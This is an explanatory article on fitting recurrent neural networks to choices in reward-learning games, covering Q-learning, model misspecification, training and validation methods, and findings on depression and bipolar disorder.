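# Recurrent neural networks fitted to choices: what they reveal about how people and language models decide

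## How is a person's choice behaviour modelled, and why use a recurrent network?

Computational psychiatry is a branch of mental-health research that uses mathematical models of learning and decision-making to describe psychiatric disorders and differences in temperament. In a typical study, people play a simple game of repeated choices for small rewards. Researchers then look for the model and the settings, or parameters, that make the players' choices most probable, and use those parameters to describe each person. Since about 2018, some researchers have replaced the usual hand-written models with recurrent neural networks, which are general-purpose learning systems with a memory. More recently, they have applied the same methods to the choices of AI language models.

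*Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) describes the premise that variations in how a brain carries out its computations may, over time, produce symptoms. For example, the punishment learning rate measures how far one bad outcome shifts a person's expectations. Someone with a high rate learns more from each bad event and could develop the negative outlook that often comes with depression and anxiety. Someone who gets little out of rewards could develop much the same outlook, but Pike and Robinson suggest that the two patients would need different treatment. A therapist would help the first to pause before changing course after a setback, and would help the second to enjoy good events more.

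Mirea, Nook and Niv (2025), in *Cognitive modeling of real-world behavior for understanding mental health*, call this the theory-driven side of the field, in contrast to the data-driven side, which uses machine learning to predict mental-health outcomes from data such as phone sensor readings and daily self-reports. They also point out that the games are artificial, with few options, little emotion and usually no other people, and that the parameters often have low reliability. Reliability varies by parameter. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 healthy people twice, two weeks apart, and found good reliability for learning rates but only fair reliability for sensitivity to reward and punishment.

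### The games

Most of the games are variations on the bandit task, named after the slot machine. On each trial the player picks one of several options, each of which pays out with a probability the player can learn only by trying it. In a drifting bandit, those probabilities or the sizes of the payouts change slowly, so an option that paid poorly earlier may be worth trying again.

In a reversal-learning task, the odds of reward change abruptly. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, used a version in which one option gave a reward on 83% of trials and the other on 17%, until the odds swapped halfway through. To do well, a player has to stay with the better option after an occasional unrewarded trial but switch once the odds have swapped.

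The two-stage task is more complicated. *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* (Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues, 2016) used an online version in which the player first chooses between two symbols. One leads to a blue state 70% of the time and an orange state 30% of the time, and the other has the opposite odds. In either state, the player then chooses between two further symbols, whose chances of paying 25 cents drift between 25% and 75%.

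Suppose the symbol that usually leads to blue happens to lead to orange, and orange pays. In model-free learning, the player repeats whatever paid and so picks the same symbol again. In model-based learning, the player uses the odds and switches, because orange paid and the other symbol is more likely to lead there. Gillan and colleagues found that in 548 people, each standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about obsessive-compulsive symptoms went with 14% less model-based learning. The result was marginal (p = 0.049), but it held up in a second sample of 1,413. There the link was strongest for a cluster of symptoms that the team labelled compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought, and they found no such link for anxiety and depression. The review *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2026) still relies on this finding.

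### Q-learning, with numbers

The workhorse model for such games is Q-learning. It keeps one number per option, the option's value Q, which is a running estimate of what the option pays. After the player chooses option A and receives reward r, the value of A changes as follows:

new Q(A) = old Q(A) + α × (r − old Q(A))

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward the player received and the reward they expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that gap the update closes. In the simplest version, the value of the unchosen option does not change. The rule is appealing partly because dopamine neurons in the midbrain encode something very like this prediction error.

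A second rule, the softmax, turns values into choice probabilities:

P(A) = exp(β × Q(A)) / (exp(β × Q(A)) + exp(β × Q(B)))

Here β is the inverse temperature. With two options, a player with β = 0 is equally likely to choose either one, and a player with a high β nearly always chooses the one with the higher value. The logit, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B, is then β × (Q(A) − Q(B)).

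Take a player with α = 0.3 and β = 3 who starts indifferent, chooses A and wins (r = 1), then chooses A again and gets nothing (r = 0). The last column adds a feature explained below.

| Moment | Q(A) | Q(B) | Logit | P(A) | P(A) with perseveration of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the rewarded choice of A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| After the unrewarded choice of A | 0.21 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

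To fit the model, the researcher starts with the player's choices and rewards, tries many values of α and β, and keeps the pair that makes the observed sequence of choices most probable.

The extra column accounts for people's tendency to repeat their last choice regardless of the reward. Modellers capture this perseveration (some papers call it perseverance or stickiness) by adding a constant κ to the exponent of whichever option the player chose last. With κ = 0.5, the player above becomes more likely to choose A after either outcome.

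### What happens when the model is wrong

Suppose a researcher leaves out κ and fits another popular model, which has separate learning rates for outcomes that are better and worse than expected. This model can reproduce the last column of the table exactly, with a learning rate of about 0.47 for the good outcome and about 0.19 for the bad one. The researcher would conclude that the player is an optimist who learns more from good outcomes than from bad ones. In fact, the player learned at a rate of 0.3 from both and simply repeated a choice.

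Two choices are too few to fit a model to, but Sugawara and Katahira showed the same distortion in full-length simulations. They simulated players with equal learning rates and strong perseveration, then fitted the two-rate model, which gave unequal estimates of the rates. When the simulated players instead had unequal rates and no perseveration, fitting a model with only the perseveration term made them appear to perseverate.

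Then they tested real people, 143 in each of two versions of the game. In the version that showed players only the outcome of the option they had chosen, the two-rate model found the familiar optimism. The optimism disappeared once the model also had a perseveration term reaching back over several past choices. With a term for the most recent choice alone, it shrank but survived. So a researcher can think of the right mechanism, write it down in slightly the wrong form, and still publish the artefact. (Unequal learning rates are not always an artefact. When Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed two published datasets that had reported them, the effect held in one and not in the other.)

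Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, doubts that people use Q-learning at all, at least in one well-studied type of task. Players had to learn which of three actions went with each of two to six pictures. If they were learning from prediction errors, a wrong answer should have made them less likely to repeat that mistake. This happened when there were few pictures, but with six, players in most of the datasets hardly avoided their earlier mistakes. Across seven datasets and 594 people, the best account combined a working memory that learns fast but forgets with a slow habit process that strengthened whichever picture-action pairing the player had just used, right or wrong. Neither part is a Q-learner, but together they pick good options often enough to look like one. Collins warns that working memory can look like a high learning rate. A standard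 analysis could therefore wrongly find a learning deficit in patients with poor working memory.

Comparisons between patients and healthy people are especially vulnerable to errors in the model. Brain-imaging studies often compute prediction errors with a single learning rate for everybody, then compare how strongly each group's brains respond to them. Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, simulated 20 patients with a learning rate of 0.2 and 20 controls with a rate of 0.4, gave both groups identical brain responses to prediction errors, and analysed everyone with a rate of 0.3. The patients' responses falsely appeared weaker, with an effect size of 0.68 standard deviations. Even when each person was fitted separately, a false difference could appear if the groups forgot old values at different rates and the model did not include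 forgetting.

The choice of model can change which abnormality researchers find in the same patients. Pike and Robinson pooled 27 studies with 3,085 participants and found no parameter that all 27 had reported. When they combined the published estimates, patients with mood and anxiety disorders differed from controls in inverse temperature but not in learning rates. They then used each study's model to simulate its participants on the same five tasks, and refitted one common set of models to the simulated data. The difference in inverse temperature nearly disappeared, and the patients had higher punishment learning rates, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The second analysis is more careful, but it still starts from parameters that the original models may have distorted.

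### Adding mechanisms by hand

Researchers usually look at where the model misfits, add a mechanism and fit again. *Association of Environmental Uncertainty With Altered Decision-making and Learning Mechanisms in Youths*, a study of young people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, arrived at a model with four parameters for its reversal task: two learning rates, a sensitivity to reinforcement (in effect β) and stickiness. *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* compared seven models. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) could draw on more than 30 models from earlier work as benchmarks for three animal tasks.

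Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) point out in *Models that learn how humans learn* that there is no good way to decide when to stop this procedure. Some choices always remain unexplained, perhaps because people are a bit random or because the model still lacks a mechanism. The fit looks the same in both cases, because a model that misses a pattern in someone's choices will give that person a lower inverse temperature, β, and make them look erratic.

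In the Horizon Task, players choose between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six. Their first choice is more variable when they have six, which the standard model attributes to extra decision noise. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of neural network on data from 1,392 people to see whether these more flexible models could find a pattern in the noise.

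When the networks had no information about who was playing, they predicted new choices no better than the standard model. Both were right about 81% of the time in the short games and 73% in the long ones. When the networks were also given each player's identity, they reached 82% and 76%, against 80% and 74% for standard models fitted to each person. So the standard model had missed something, and much of it seems to have been particular to individuals. But the long games stayed harder to predict with every network the team tried. This suggests that inventing more mechanisms to close that gap would have been wasted effort, though it doesn't prove that the remaining variability is random, since another model might find a pattern in it.

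### From Q-learning to a recurrent network

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one trial to the next. On each trial it combines the old hidden state with the latest choice and reward to get a new hidden state, and then reads a prediction off that:

new hidden state = f(old hidden state, last choice, last reward)

probabilities of the next choice = softmax(g(new hidden state))

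*mini-psych-agent* (2026) fits one such network per psychological task, using essentially this pair of equations. Fitting means adjusting the weights in the functions f and g until the network assigns high probability to the choices people made.

Q-learning already has this form. Its hidden state is the pair of values, its f is the update rule, and its g multiplies those values by β. In the worked example, the hidden state started at (0, 0), moved to (0.30, 0) after the reward, and then to (0.21, 0). Perseveration adds one more number to the state, a record of the last choice. As Ji-An and colleagues stress, the classical models and the networks have the same inputs and outputs and differ in how they turn one into the other. A network therefore keeps this form but removes restrictions on f.

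The Q-learning update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old value and adds a fraction α of the new reward, with the same α on every trial. The two common kinds of recurrent unit, the LSTM and the GRU, also combine old and new, but gates set the proportions, and the network recomputes the gates on every trial from its inputs and its own hidden state. A network can therefore learn fast after one kind of event and slowly after another. It can even make a reward *lower* the chance of repeating a choice, which a basic Q-learner with a positive β cannot do at any setting. Researchers don't have to think of these possibilities in advance. This appealed to Dezfouli and colleagues, who fitted LSTM networks to the choices of people with depression and bipolar disorder.

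Ji-An and colleagues separate a model's variables, which change from trial to trial, from its parameters, which stay fixed after fitting. The basic Q-learner above has two of each. A network with one or two GRU units has only one or two variables but 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the classical models. To check whether this flexibility would add complexity that the behaviour lacked, they simulated players that followed known classical models. Small networks predicted those players' choices as well as the true models did.

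"Learning" refers to two processes here. The network's weights change only while the researcher is fitting it. The weights are then fixed, but the network's predictions still change from trial to trial because each new reward changes its hidden state. These changes in prediction model how the person learns.

A researcher who uses a recurrent network gives up named parameters such as Q-learning's learning rate, which a clinician can compare between patients, though it may be distorted. The network instead has dozens or thousands of weights that mean nothing individually, so extracting what it has learned about a patient takes further work.

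### Fitted networks and task-trained networks

Neuroscientists have a longer history of using task-trained recurrent networks, which learn to earn reward in a task without being trained on anyone's choices. A fitted network instead learns to predict the choices that a particular person, animal or group made. If a patient keeps pressing the button that gives less reward, a good fitted network will predict those presses.

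Task-trained networks are useful for studying why brains decide as they do. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, trained one on a noisy perceptual task. It learned to trade speed for accuracy and to revise its decisions when new information arrived, much as primates do. This is evidence that the demands of the task can be enough to produce such abilities, but a clinician can learn little about an individual from it. *Setting up for failure* (2025), which aims for networks that reproduce people's errors, criticises task-trained networks for rarely matching behaviour beyond general competence.

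Ji-An and colleagues compared networks fitted to the choices of monkeys, rats and mice with ideal Bayesian observers, which know the structure of the task and draw the best possible inferences from each outcome. The fitted networks predicted the animals' choices better, which means that the animals, too, were not playing optimally. Psychiatry is mostly interested in such departures from optimal play, and training a network only to win does not teach it to reproduce them.

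## How is a recurrent network fitted to choices and checked?

Researchers fit the network to a log of a player's session, which records the choice and reward on each trial. They convert each trial into a few numbers, run the network through the trials in order, and compare its prediction for each one with the player's choice. They then adjust the network's weights to improve the predictions, and repeat the process hundreds or thousands of times. The hard part is knowing when to stop, and checking that the network has learned how the player decides rather than chance patterns in one session.

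### From a trial to a prediction

In a game with two buttons, Dezfouli and colleagues code each trial as three numbers. Two record the choice, as (1, 0) for the left button and (0, 1) for the right, and the third is 1 if the player got a reward and 0 if not. For the two-stage task, Ji-An and colleagues also give the network the second-stage state the player reached.

Call these inputs x and the old hidden state h. A GRU computes the new hidden state in four steps:

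reset gate: s = σ(W₁x + U₁h + b₁)

update gate: z = σ(W₂x + U₂h + b₂)

candidate: n = tanh(W₃x + b₃ + s × (U₃h + c₃))

new hidden state = (1 − z) × n + z × h

W, U, b and c are the weights. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The candidate is the proposed new content for the state. The update gate sets how much of the old state is kept, and the reset gate sets how much the old state influences the candidate. In a network with several units, each unit has its own gates.

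Suppose z stays at 0.7 and the candidate is near 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise. A unit that starts at 0 then moves to 0.30 after a win and from there to 0.21 after a following loss, as Q(A) did in the earlier example with a learning rate of 0.3. If z goes to 1 whenever the player picks B, the unit keeps its value for A on those trials. So with suitable weights, a GRU can behave like a Q-learner.

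The network then takes weighted sums of the hidden state, one per option, and a softmax turns these into choice probabilities. Ji-An and colleagues preferred the GRU to the LSTM because a GRU's hidden state is its whole memory, which makes the GRU easier to study. An LSTM carries a second set of numbers alongside its output.

### Scoring the predictions

On each trial the network receives the player's real history, even where its own predictions were wrong. The surprise at a choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to that choice. The loss is the average surprise, also known as the negative log-likelihood per trial.

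Say the network gave probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 to a player's three choices:

| Probability given to the actual choice | Surprise |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Mean | 0.83 |

Guessing 50:50 every time would have given a loss of 0.69 per trial, so this network did worse than random guessing, even though it favoured the right option on two trials out of three. This is because it gave a fairly high probability to the wrong option on the third trial. Dezfouli and colleagues also report the percentage of correct predictions, but they rely on the log measure because it takes confidence into account.

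Some researchers convert the loss back into a probability. Here that gives exp(−0.83), or about 0.44, against 0.50 for guessing. Katahira (2025), in *Excessive Flexibility?*, scored several models this way on two sets of human bandit data. They scored 0.54 to 0.56 on data collected online and 0.60 to 0.63 on data from a laboratory. So even a respectable model may predict a single choice only slightly better than guessing, and the models differ from each other by even less.

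For each weight, the computer calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. Ji-An and colleagues also add a penalty on the size of the recurrent weights (the ones that multiply the old hidden state), which pushes weights that contribute little towards zero.

### When to stop training

A flexible network that trains for too long will start to fit the noise. Its loss on the training data keeps falling, but its predictions for new data get worse. The usual remedy is early stopping, in which researchers set some data aside for validation, track the loss on those data during training, and keep the version of the network that did best on them. Ji-An and colleagues stopped training after 200 rounds without improvement.

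The point at which training has to stop gives some indication of how random a player's choices are. In *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024) simulated 300 players with different amounts of randomness in their choices and trained a separate network on each. The more random the player's choices, the sooner training had to stop, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.74 depending on the rule the players followed. But the stopping point also depends on the number of trials and the size of the network, so it can only be used to compare players when both are the same.

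Stopping training too soon can also hide differences in how players learn. Katahira trained a network on simulated players who learned at a rate of 0.8 from outcomes better than expected and 0.2 from outcomes worse than expected. After 600 training steps, the network made choices that reflected both rates. After only 100 steps, its choices implied that both rates were around 0.3 to 0.4, so the difference had almost disappeared. This failure would be hard to spot with real data because the true rates are unknown.

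The final test needs data that researchers haven't used to fit the network or choose its settings. This rules out the validation data, which they have already used to choose when to stop training and often the network's size and penalty. If they compare enough candidates, one will do well on the validation data by luck.

Nested cross-validation provides such data without wasting much. Ji-An and colleagues cut each animal's record into blocks of about 150 trials and divided the blocks into ten groups, or folds. They set one fold aside for testing. They trained networks on eight of the other nine folds and validated them on the remaining one, rotating until each of the nine had served for validation. They then picked the best network and scored it once on the test fold. They repeated this procedure with each of the ten folds as the test fold and averaged the scores.

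With only 101 people, Dezfouli and colleagues chose the network's size and training time using the same held-out people on whom they reported its accuracy, which tends to overstate that accuracy. As a check, they chose the settings for each group using the other two groups. The accuracy was similar, so their original method probably inflated it very little.

### Why not count parameters?

Researchers who use classical models often fit each model to all the choices, without holding any out, and then penalize it for complexity with the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion (AIC or BIC). Both penalties grow with the number of parameters, and BIC's also grows with the number of trials.

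The number of weights in a network is a poor measure of its complexity. Early stopping and weight penalties leave many weights with little effect on its predictions, and different settings of the weights can produce identical predictions. Suppose a network with 80 weights and a classical model with 3 parameters are both fitted to 1,000 trials. To get a better BIC, which penalizes every weight, the network would need a loss about 0.27 lower per trial, when pure guessing gives a loss of only 0.69. Hardly any network could achieve that, however well it predicted new choices.

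Ji-An and colleagues explain that the theory behind AIC and BIC assumes each parameter has its own detectable effect on the predictions, at least near the best fit. Neural networks violate this assumption, and their effective number of parameters is hard to work out. They add that these criteria at best estimate how well a model would predict new choices after histories it was trained on, whereas cross-validation also tests it on new histories.

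### Holding out trials, sessions or people

What a test score means depends on what the researchers held out.

Individual trials are the most awkward to hold out, because each choice depends on the ones before it. Cutting a session in two doesn't solve this, since people may play differently late in a session. For their human data, Ji-An and colleagues instead split trials at random across the whole session. In a bandit task with 150 trials, they used 110 for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing. The network received the whole session as input, but during training only its predictions on the 110 training trials counted towards the loss.

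A held-out choice still enters the network as part of the history for later trials, which could leak information about it into training. But the network is not trained to predict that choice, and Ji-An and colleagues found no leak when they tried the method on artificial choices. Still, the test is an easy one, because it measures how well the network fills gaps in a session it has mostly been trained on.

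Holding out a whole session tests whether the network has learned something about the players that lasts. Katahira used a dataset in which 40 people played 160 trials and returned about a week later to play again with new pictures. He trained the network on the first session and tested it on the second. Ger and colleagues used sessions months apart, up to about a year and a half. They point out that a poor score could mean the player had changed strategy in the meantime.

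With data from enough people, researchers can test a network on people it was not trained on. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) collected 617,871 trials from 862 people playing a four-armed drifting bandit. They trained on 690 people, used 86 to choose settings and tested on the remaining 86, who had played with different reward schedules. A network that predicts the test group's choices well has learned something general about how people play, which researchers need before they can draw conclusions about new patients.

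However, if all of a person's data are in the test set, a researcher can't estimate that person's learning rate for a classical model, so everyone has to share one set of parameters. Katahira warns that this can make a correct classical model look inadequate, partly because a network trained on many people can adapt to a new person during the session.

### How much data a network needs

Ji-An and colleagues cut down their animal datasets to find how much data a network needs to beat the classical models. A network fitted to a single animal needed between 500 and 3,000 trials for training and validation. With fewer trials, it did worse than the classical models. Animal experiments can supply enough data, and the 17 mice in one of their tasks averaged about 13,500 trials each. But the people in their human datasets completed only 150 to 200 trials each, and few patients would complete thousands.

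Pooling everyone's data overcomes the shortage. In the large dataset of Eckstein and colleagues, the network's advantage over the best classical model kept growing as they added training data. But a single pooled network describes people in general, while psychiatrists usually want a description of each person.

Ji-An and colleagues get both by using a technique called knowledge distillation. They first train a fairly large network, the teacher, on all the subjects together. Along with each trial's choice and reward, the teacher receives a subject embedding, a short list of numbers that identifies the subject. Training adjusts these numbers together with the weights, so the embedding comes to encode how that subject differs from the others.

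Then they train a tiny network, the student, for each subject. The student goes through that subject's trials, but it learns to match the teacher's probabilities, not the subject's choices. For two options, its loss on each trial is:

loss = −[teacher's P(A) × log(student's P(A)) + teacher's P(B) × log(student's P(B))]

This helps because a single choice is only weak evidence of how likely the mouse was to make it. A mouse that picks A might have had a 0.55 or a 0.95 probability of doing so. The teacher gives the student an estimate of that probability, based on what it learned from this mouse and the others, so the student learns more from each trial.

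They tested this on one representative mouse, in a version of the two-stage task where the odds linking choices to states also reverse from time to time. A network trained only on that mouse's choices needed 3,000 trials to beat the best classical model. A student needed only 350, which is close to the length of a human experiment. But the teacher had also trained on data from 16 other mice, so the method needs only 350 trials from a new subject once a large dataset from similar subjects exists.

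Some of the gain may also come from sharing information across subjects rather than from using networks. Ji-An and colleagues fitted their classical models to one subject at a time, but classical models can also share information across subjects if they are fitted to everyone in a hierarchical model. A further risk, particularly for psychiatry, is that if a patient plays in a way that almost nobody else in the dataset does, the teacher may describe that patient badly, and the student will learn the same error.

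### Letting the network play

A low loss on held-out data shows that a network can predict a player's next choice from their real history up to that point. If the player seldom switches, even the rule "repeat the last choice" will predict most choices correctly. But a simulated player following that rule would press the same button throughout the game.

On-policy simulation exposes this kind of failure. Researchers freeze the network's weights and run it on the task. On each trial, they sample a choice from the network's probabilities, draw a reward according to the task's odds, and feed both back in as the next input. They then compare the network's choices with the original players', for example in how often it picks the better option.

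Dezfouli and colleagues did this with one network for each of their three groups. All three networks chose the better button more often than the worse one, although nothing in their training specified that rewards were desirable. Their preference was weaker than people's. Healthy people chose the better button 27 percentage points more often than the worse one, while the network fitted to them chose it 19 points more often. For people with depression, the gap was 15 points, compared with 6 for their network. The prediction scores alone would not have shown that the networks' preferences were weaker.

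In an off-policy simulation, the researcher sets the sequence of choices and rewards, and the network only predicts the next choice. Dezfouli and colleagues fed their networks ten presses of the right button followed by twenty of the left, and changed only the timing of the rewards between simulations. Any difference between simulations in the prediction for a given trial must therefore come from the rewards. No experimenter could do this with a person, who would make their own choices and remember the previous simulation.

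The weakness of this method is that a researcher has to think of the right history to simulate. The long, steady runs in the first set of simulations did not show the back-and-forth switching that was clear in the patients' data. So Dezfouli and colleagues designed a mixed simulation to test whether a short burst of switching would lead to more switching. They forced the network to press right six times and then left, right, left. From the tenth trial, they let it choose for itself, always taking the option it rated more probable.

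### Testing the method on players whose rule is known

Nobody knows the true rule that real players follow, so researchers also test their methods on simulated players. In a recovery test, they write a rule, simulate players who follow it, fit a network to the simulated choices and compare the network's choice probabilities directly with those the rule produces.

Katahira ran a simple version with 100 simulated players, all using the same variant of Q-learning, in which the value of an unchosen option fades over time. The GRU's probabilities matched the true ones almost perfectly, but the test was easy because even a network with one unit and no gates can reproduce that rule exactly. When the unchosen values did not fade, as in standard Q-learning, one GRU unit was no longer enough, and networks with two or more did much better. In the simulations by Ji-An and colleagues, too, the best network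 had as many units as the true rule had variables.

Ger and colleagues set a harder test, closer to a researcher's real situation. Their 300 simulated players did the two-stage task under three different rules, including pure habit and the usual mixture of model-based and model-free learning. Under each rule, only the true model had a better average score than the network on new choices. They then imagined a researcher who knew only one of the three rules and had to decide whether each player followed it. If the researcher took a better score for the network as a sign of some other rule, about 86% of these decisions would be right, compared with about 70% using logistic regression, a simpler all-purpose model.

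These results make it less likely that a flaw in the method explains a network's poor fit to a person. But they cover only the rules that researchers simulated, and people may follow others.

A model can also predict choices well without recovering the rule that produced them. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) simulated players of a four-armed drifting bandit who, apart from some random choices, picked the option with the highest learned value. A language model fine-tuned on their choices predicted new players almost as well as the true rule did, with a loss of 0.39 against 0.36. Xie then replaced each player's rewards with another player's but kept the choices the same. The true rule's loss rose by 2.07, because its predictions depended on the rewards. The language model's loss rose by only 0.19, and a GRU's by 0.46.

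The likely reason is that past choices already reflect the rewards that led to them. Someone who has picked the same option ten times in a row has probably been winning with it, so a model can predict the eleventh choice without relying much on the rewards. A recovery test that compared only prediction losses on ordinary held-out data would not have revealed this.

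## What have fitted networks shown about depression, bipolar disorder and differences between people?

Most of what fitted networks have shown about psychiatric patients comes from 101 young people in Sydney, who each spent about ten minutes pressing two buttons to win snacks. Dezfouli and colleagues recruited 34 people with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder (in which episodes of depression and mania alternate) and 34 healthy controls of similar age, IQ and education. Two later papers reanalysed the same choices with different networks, which adds detail but can't show whether the findings hold for other patients.

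The game had 12 blocks of 40 seconds. In each block, the better button paid out on 25%, 12.5% or 8% of presses and the other on 5%. Players had to work out which button was better. They pressed at their own pace to win M&Ms or barbecue-flavoured crackers, and averaged more than 1,200 presses over the game.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted one LSTM to each group and compared it with four simpler models. Two were Q-learning models, with and without perseveration. The third was a generalised Q-learning model that they built. For each button, it kept two values, updated at different learning rates, and two running records of how often the player had pressed it. The fourth was a logistic regression, which predicted each press from a weighted sum of the previous 18 presses and rewards.

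The LSTMs predicted the choices of new people better than any of these models. Compared with logistic regression, the best of the four, they lowered the average surprise per press by 0.07 for healthy people, 0.11 for people with depression and 0.13 for people with bipolar disorder. So the simpler models missed more of the pattern in the patients' choices than in healthy people's, and could have made the patients look more erratic than they were.

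### Switching after a reward

Healthy people and people with depression were both about 11 percentage points less likely to press the same button again after a reward than after no reward, the opposite of what one would expect. In the bipolar group the drop was only 3 points, which could easily be chance. When the LSTMs were run on the same game, the drop was 8 points for the healthy group, 9 for the depression group and 0 for the bipolar group.

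Standard Q-learning cannot produce this pattern. Suppose a player values button A at 0.10 and button B at 0.05, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a β of 3. If the player presses A and it pays, the value of A rises to 0.37 and the probability of pressing A again is 0.72. If it doesn't pay, the value falls to 0.07 and the probability is 0.51. Other learning rates and positive values of β change the size of this gap but not its direction. Adding perseveration would not reverse the gap, because it raises both probabilities. A negative β would, but the model would then come to prefer the button that pays less.

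The players preferred the better button, even though rewards seemed to drive them away from it. The off-policy simulations described earlier, in which only the rewards varied, help to explain why. In the healthy group's LSTM, each reward caused a dip in the predicted probability of staying, but the dip was smaller if the button had already produced more rewards. Since the better button produces rewards more often, a player who follows this pattern will leave it less readily than the worse one.

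The players' own choices fit this account. In all three groups, people were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to stay after a reward if the button had already rewarded them more than twice since they switched to it than if it had not rewarded them at all. On its own, this comparison would be weak evidence, because people usually get several rewards from one button only during a long stay, and long stays come disproportionately from people who seldom switch. The simulations avoid this problem because they always used the same presses.

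Logistic regression also reproduced this pattern, by giving recent rewards a negative weight and older ones a positive weight, and generalised Q-learning could too, so finding it did not strictly require a neural network. But Dezfouli and colleagues designed the generalised model after seeing standard Q-learning fail, whereas the LSTM needed no such redesign.

### Alternating between the buttons

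The patients' most distinctive habit was switching back and forth between buttons. Dezfouli and colleagues divided each person's presses into runs, or stretches on one button before a switch. About 17% of healthy people's runs were a single press, compared with 37% in the depression group and 45% in the bipolar group. After switching, patients had a 40% to 50% chance of switching straight back.

People with bipolar disorder also tended to follow a short run of presses on one button with a run of about the same length on the other, such as left twice, right twice, then left twice again. People with depression did so to a lesser extent. The LSTMs reproduced this pattern. Logistic regression and generalised Q-learning could alternate on single presses to some extent, but not in longer runs, even when the Q-learning model had ten values per button instead of two. To match run lengths, a model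 has to track the length of the last run and compare it with the current one, which a weighted sum of past events does poorly.

In the mixed simulation described earlier, the LSTM fitted to healthy people settled on a single button after the forced burst of switching, while the LSTMs fitted to the two patient groups kept alternating.

Each LSTM learned from a whole group, so its predictions may reflect differences between these patients rather than a tendency for a little switching to set off more. Suppose some patients alternate throughout the game and others hardly ever do. A burst of switching would then be a sign that the current player is one of the alternators, and a network that had learned this would predict more alternation, even if no patient's switching ever triggered more. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a network can use early choices to infer what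 kind of person is playing, which the player's brain doesn't do.

Medication could also explain the alternation. Patients continued their usual treatment, and 77% of those with depression and 85% of those with bipolar disorder were taking medication. In the bipolar group, 73% took mood stabilisers or anticonvulsants, compared with 9% in the depression group. The study can't show whether the alternation comes from the illness or its treatment.

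### Can the networks diagnose people?

If the groups play differently, the networks should help identify which group a new person belongs to. Dezfouli and colleagues held out one person at a time and refitted that person's group network without them. They then checked which of the three networks best predicted the person's choices and used that network's group as the diagnosis.

| Actual group | Classified as healthy | Classified as depression | Classified as bipolar |
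|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (34) | 22 | 8 | 4 |
| Depression (34) | 13 | 16 | 5 |
| Bipolar (33) | 9 | 9 | 15 |

The LSTMs were correct about 52% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%. When each group was considered separately, they did significantly better than chance only for the healthy group. Generalised Q-learning got 50% right and logistic regression 46%, so the LSTMs got two or three more people right than Q-learning did.

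The result looks no better when the task is only to tell patients from healthy people. Counting either patient label as correct for either patient group, the networks classified 67 of the 101 people correctly, the same number as if everyone had been labelled a patient. Unlike that rule, the networks classified most of the healthy people correctly, but a clinic could not rely on a test that missed a third of patients and wrongly flagged a third of healthy people.

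Dezfouli and colleagues were not surprised, because people with the same diagnosis vary widely in how they respond to treatment and probably also in how they learn and choose. A model can also become better at predicting choices without becoming better at diagnosis, for example by capturing a habit common to all three groups. The simpler models had apparently already captured most of the differences that helped to separate the groups.

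### Giving each person a position

A network fitted to a whole group describes an average patient, who may not resemble any real one. *Disentangled behavioral representations* (Dezfouli, Ashtiani and colleagues, 2019) instead describes each person with two numbers, which can be plotted as a point. People who make similar choices should be close together.

The system has three parts. A recurrent network called the encoder reads a whole block of someone's choices and rewards and compresses it into two numbers, z₁ and z₂. A second network, the decoder, turns these two numbers into a full set of weights for a GRU. The GRU then predicts each choice in the block, trial by trial. A GRU with five units and two options, for example, has 145 weights, and the decoder would compute all of them from z₁ and z₂. Because the GRU's weights depend on the person only through these two numbers, training pushes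 the encoder to put the most useful information into them.

Good predictions alone would not make the numbers easy to interpret. Each might stand for a mixture of several habits. So the researchers added two penalties to the usual loss. One pushes the points towards a round, bell-shaped cloud, in which knowing a person's z₁ says nothing about their z₂. The other concerns the effects of the numbers on behaviour. If u is the logit of choosing A over B, it penalises the size of

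∂²u / ∂z₁∂z₂

The penalty measures how much the effect of z₁ on the logit, u, depends on z₂. If u = 2z₁ + z₂, raising z₁ by 1 adds 2 to the logit whatever z₂ is, so the penalty is zero. If u = z₁ × z₂, raising z₁ by 1 adds z₂ to the logit, so the penalty is positive. The researchers applied the penalty to logits because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which forces the effects to interact near those limits.

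They first tried the system on 1,500 simulated Q-learners that differed in β and in perseveration, κ. The encoder was not given these parameters, but z₁ came to track κ and z₂ to track β. Without the penalty on interactions, z₁ and z₂ each reflected a mixture of both. The test was favourable, though, because in the usual form of that model the logit is already a sum of a value term and a perseveration term, which is the structure the penalty encourages.

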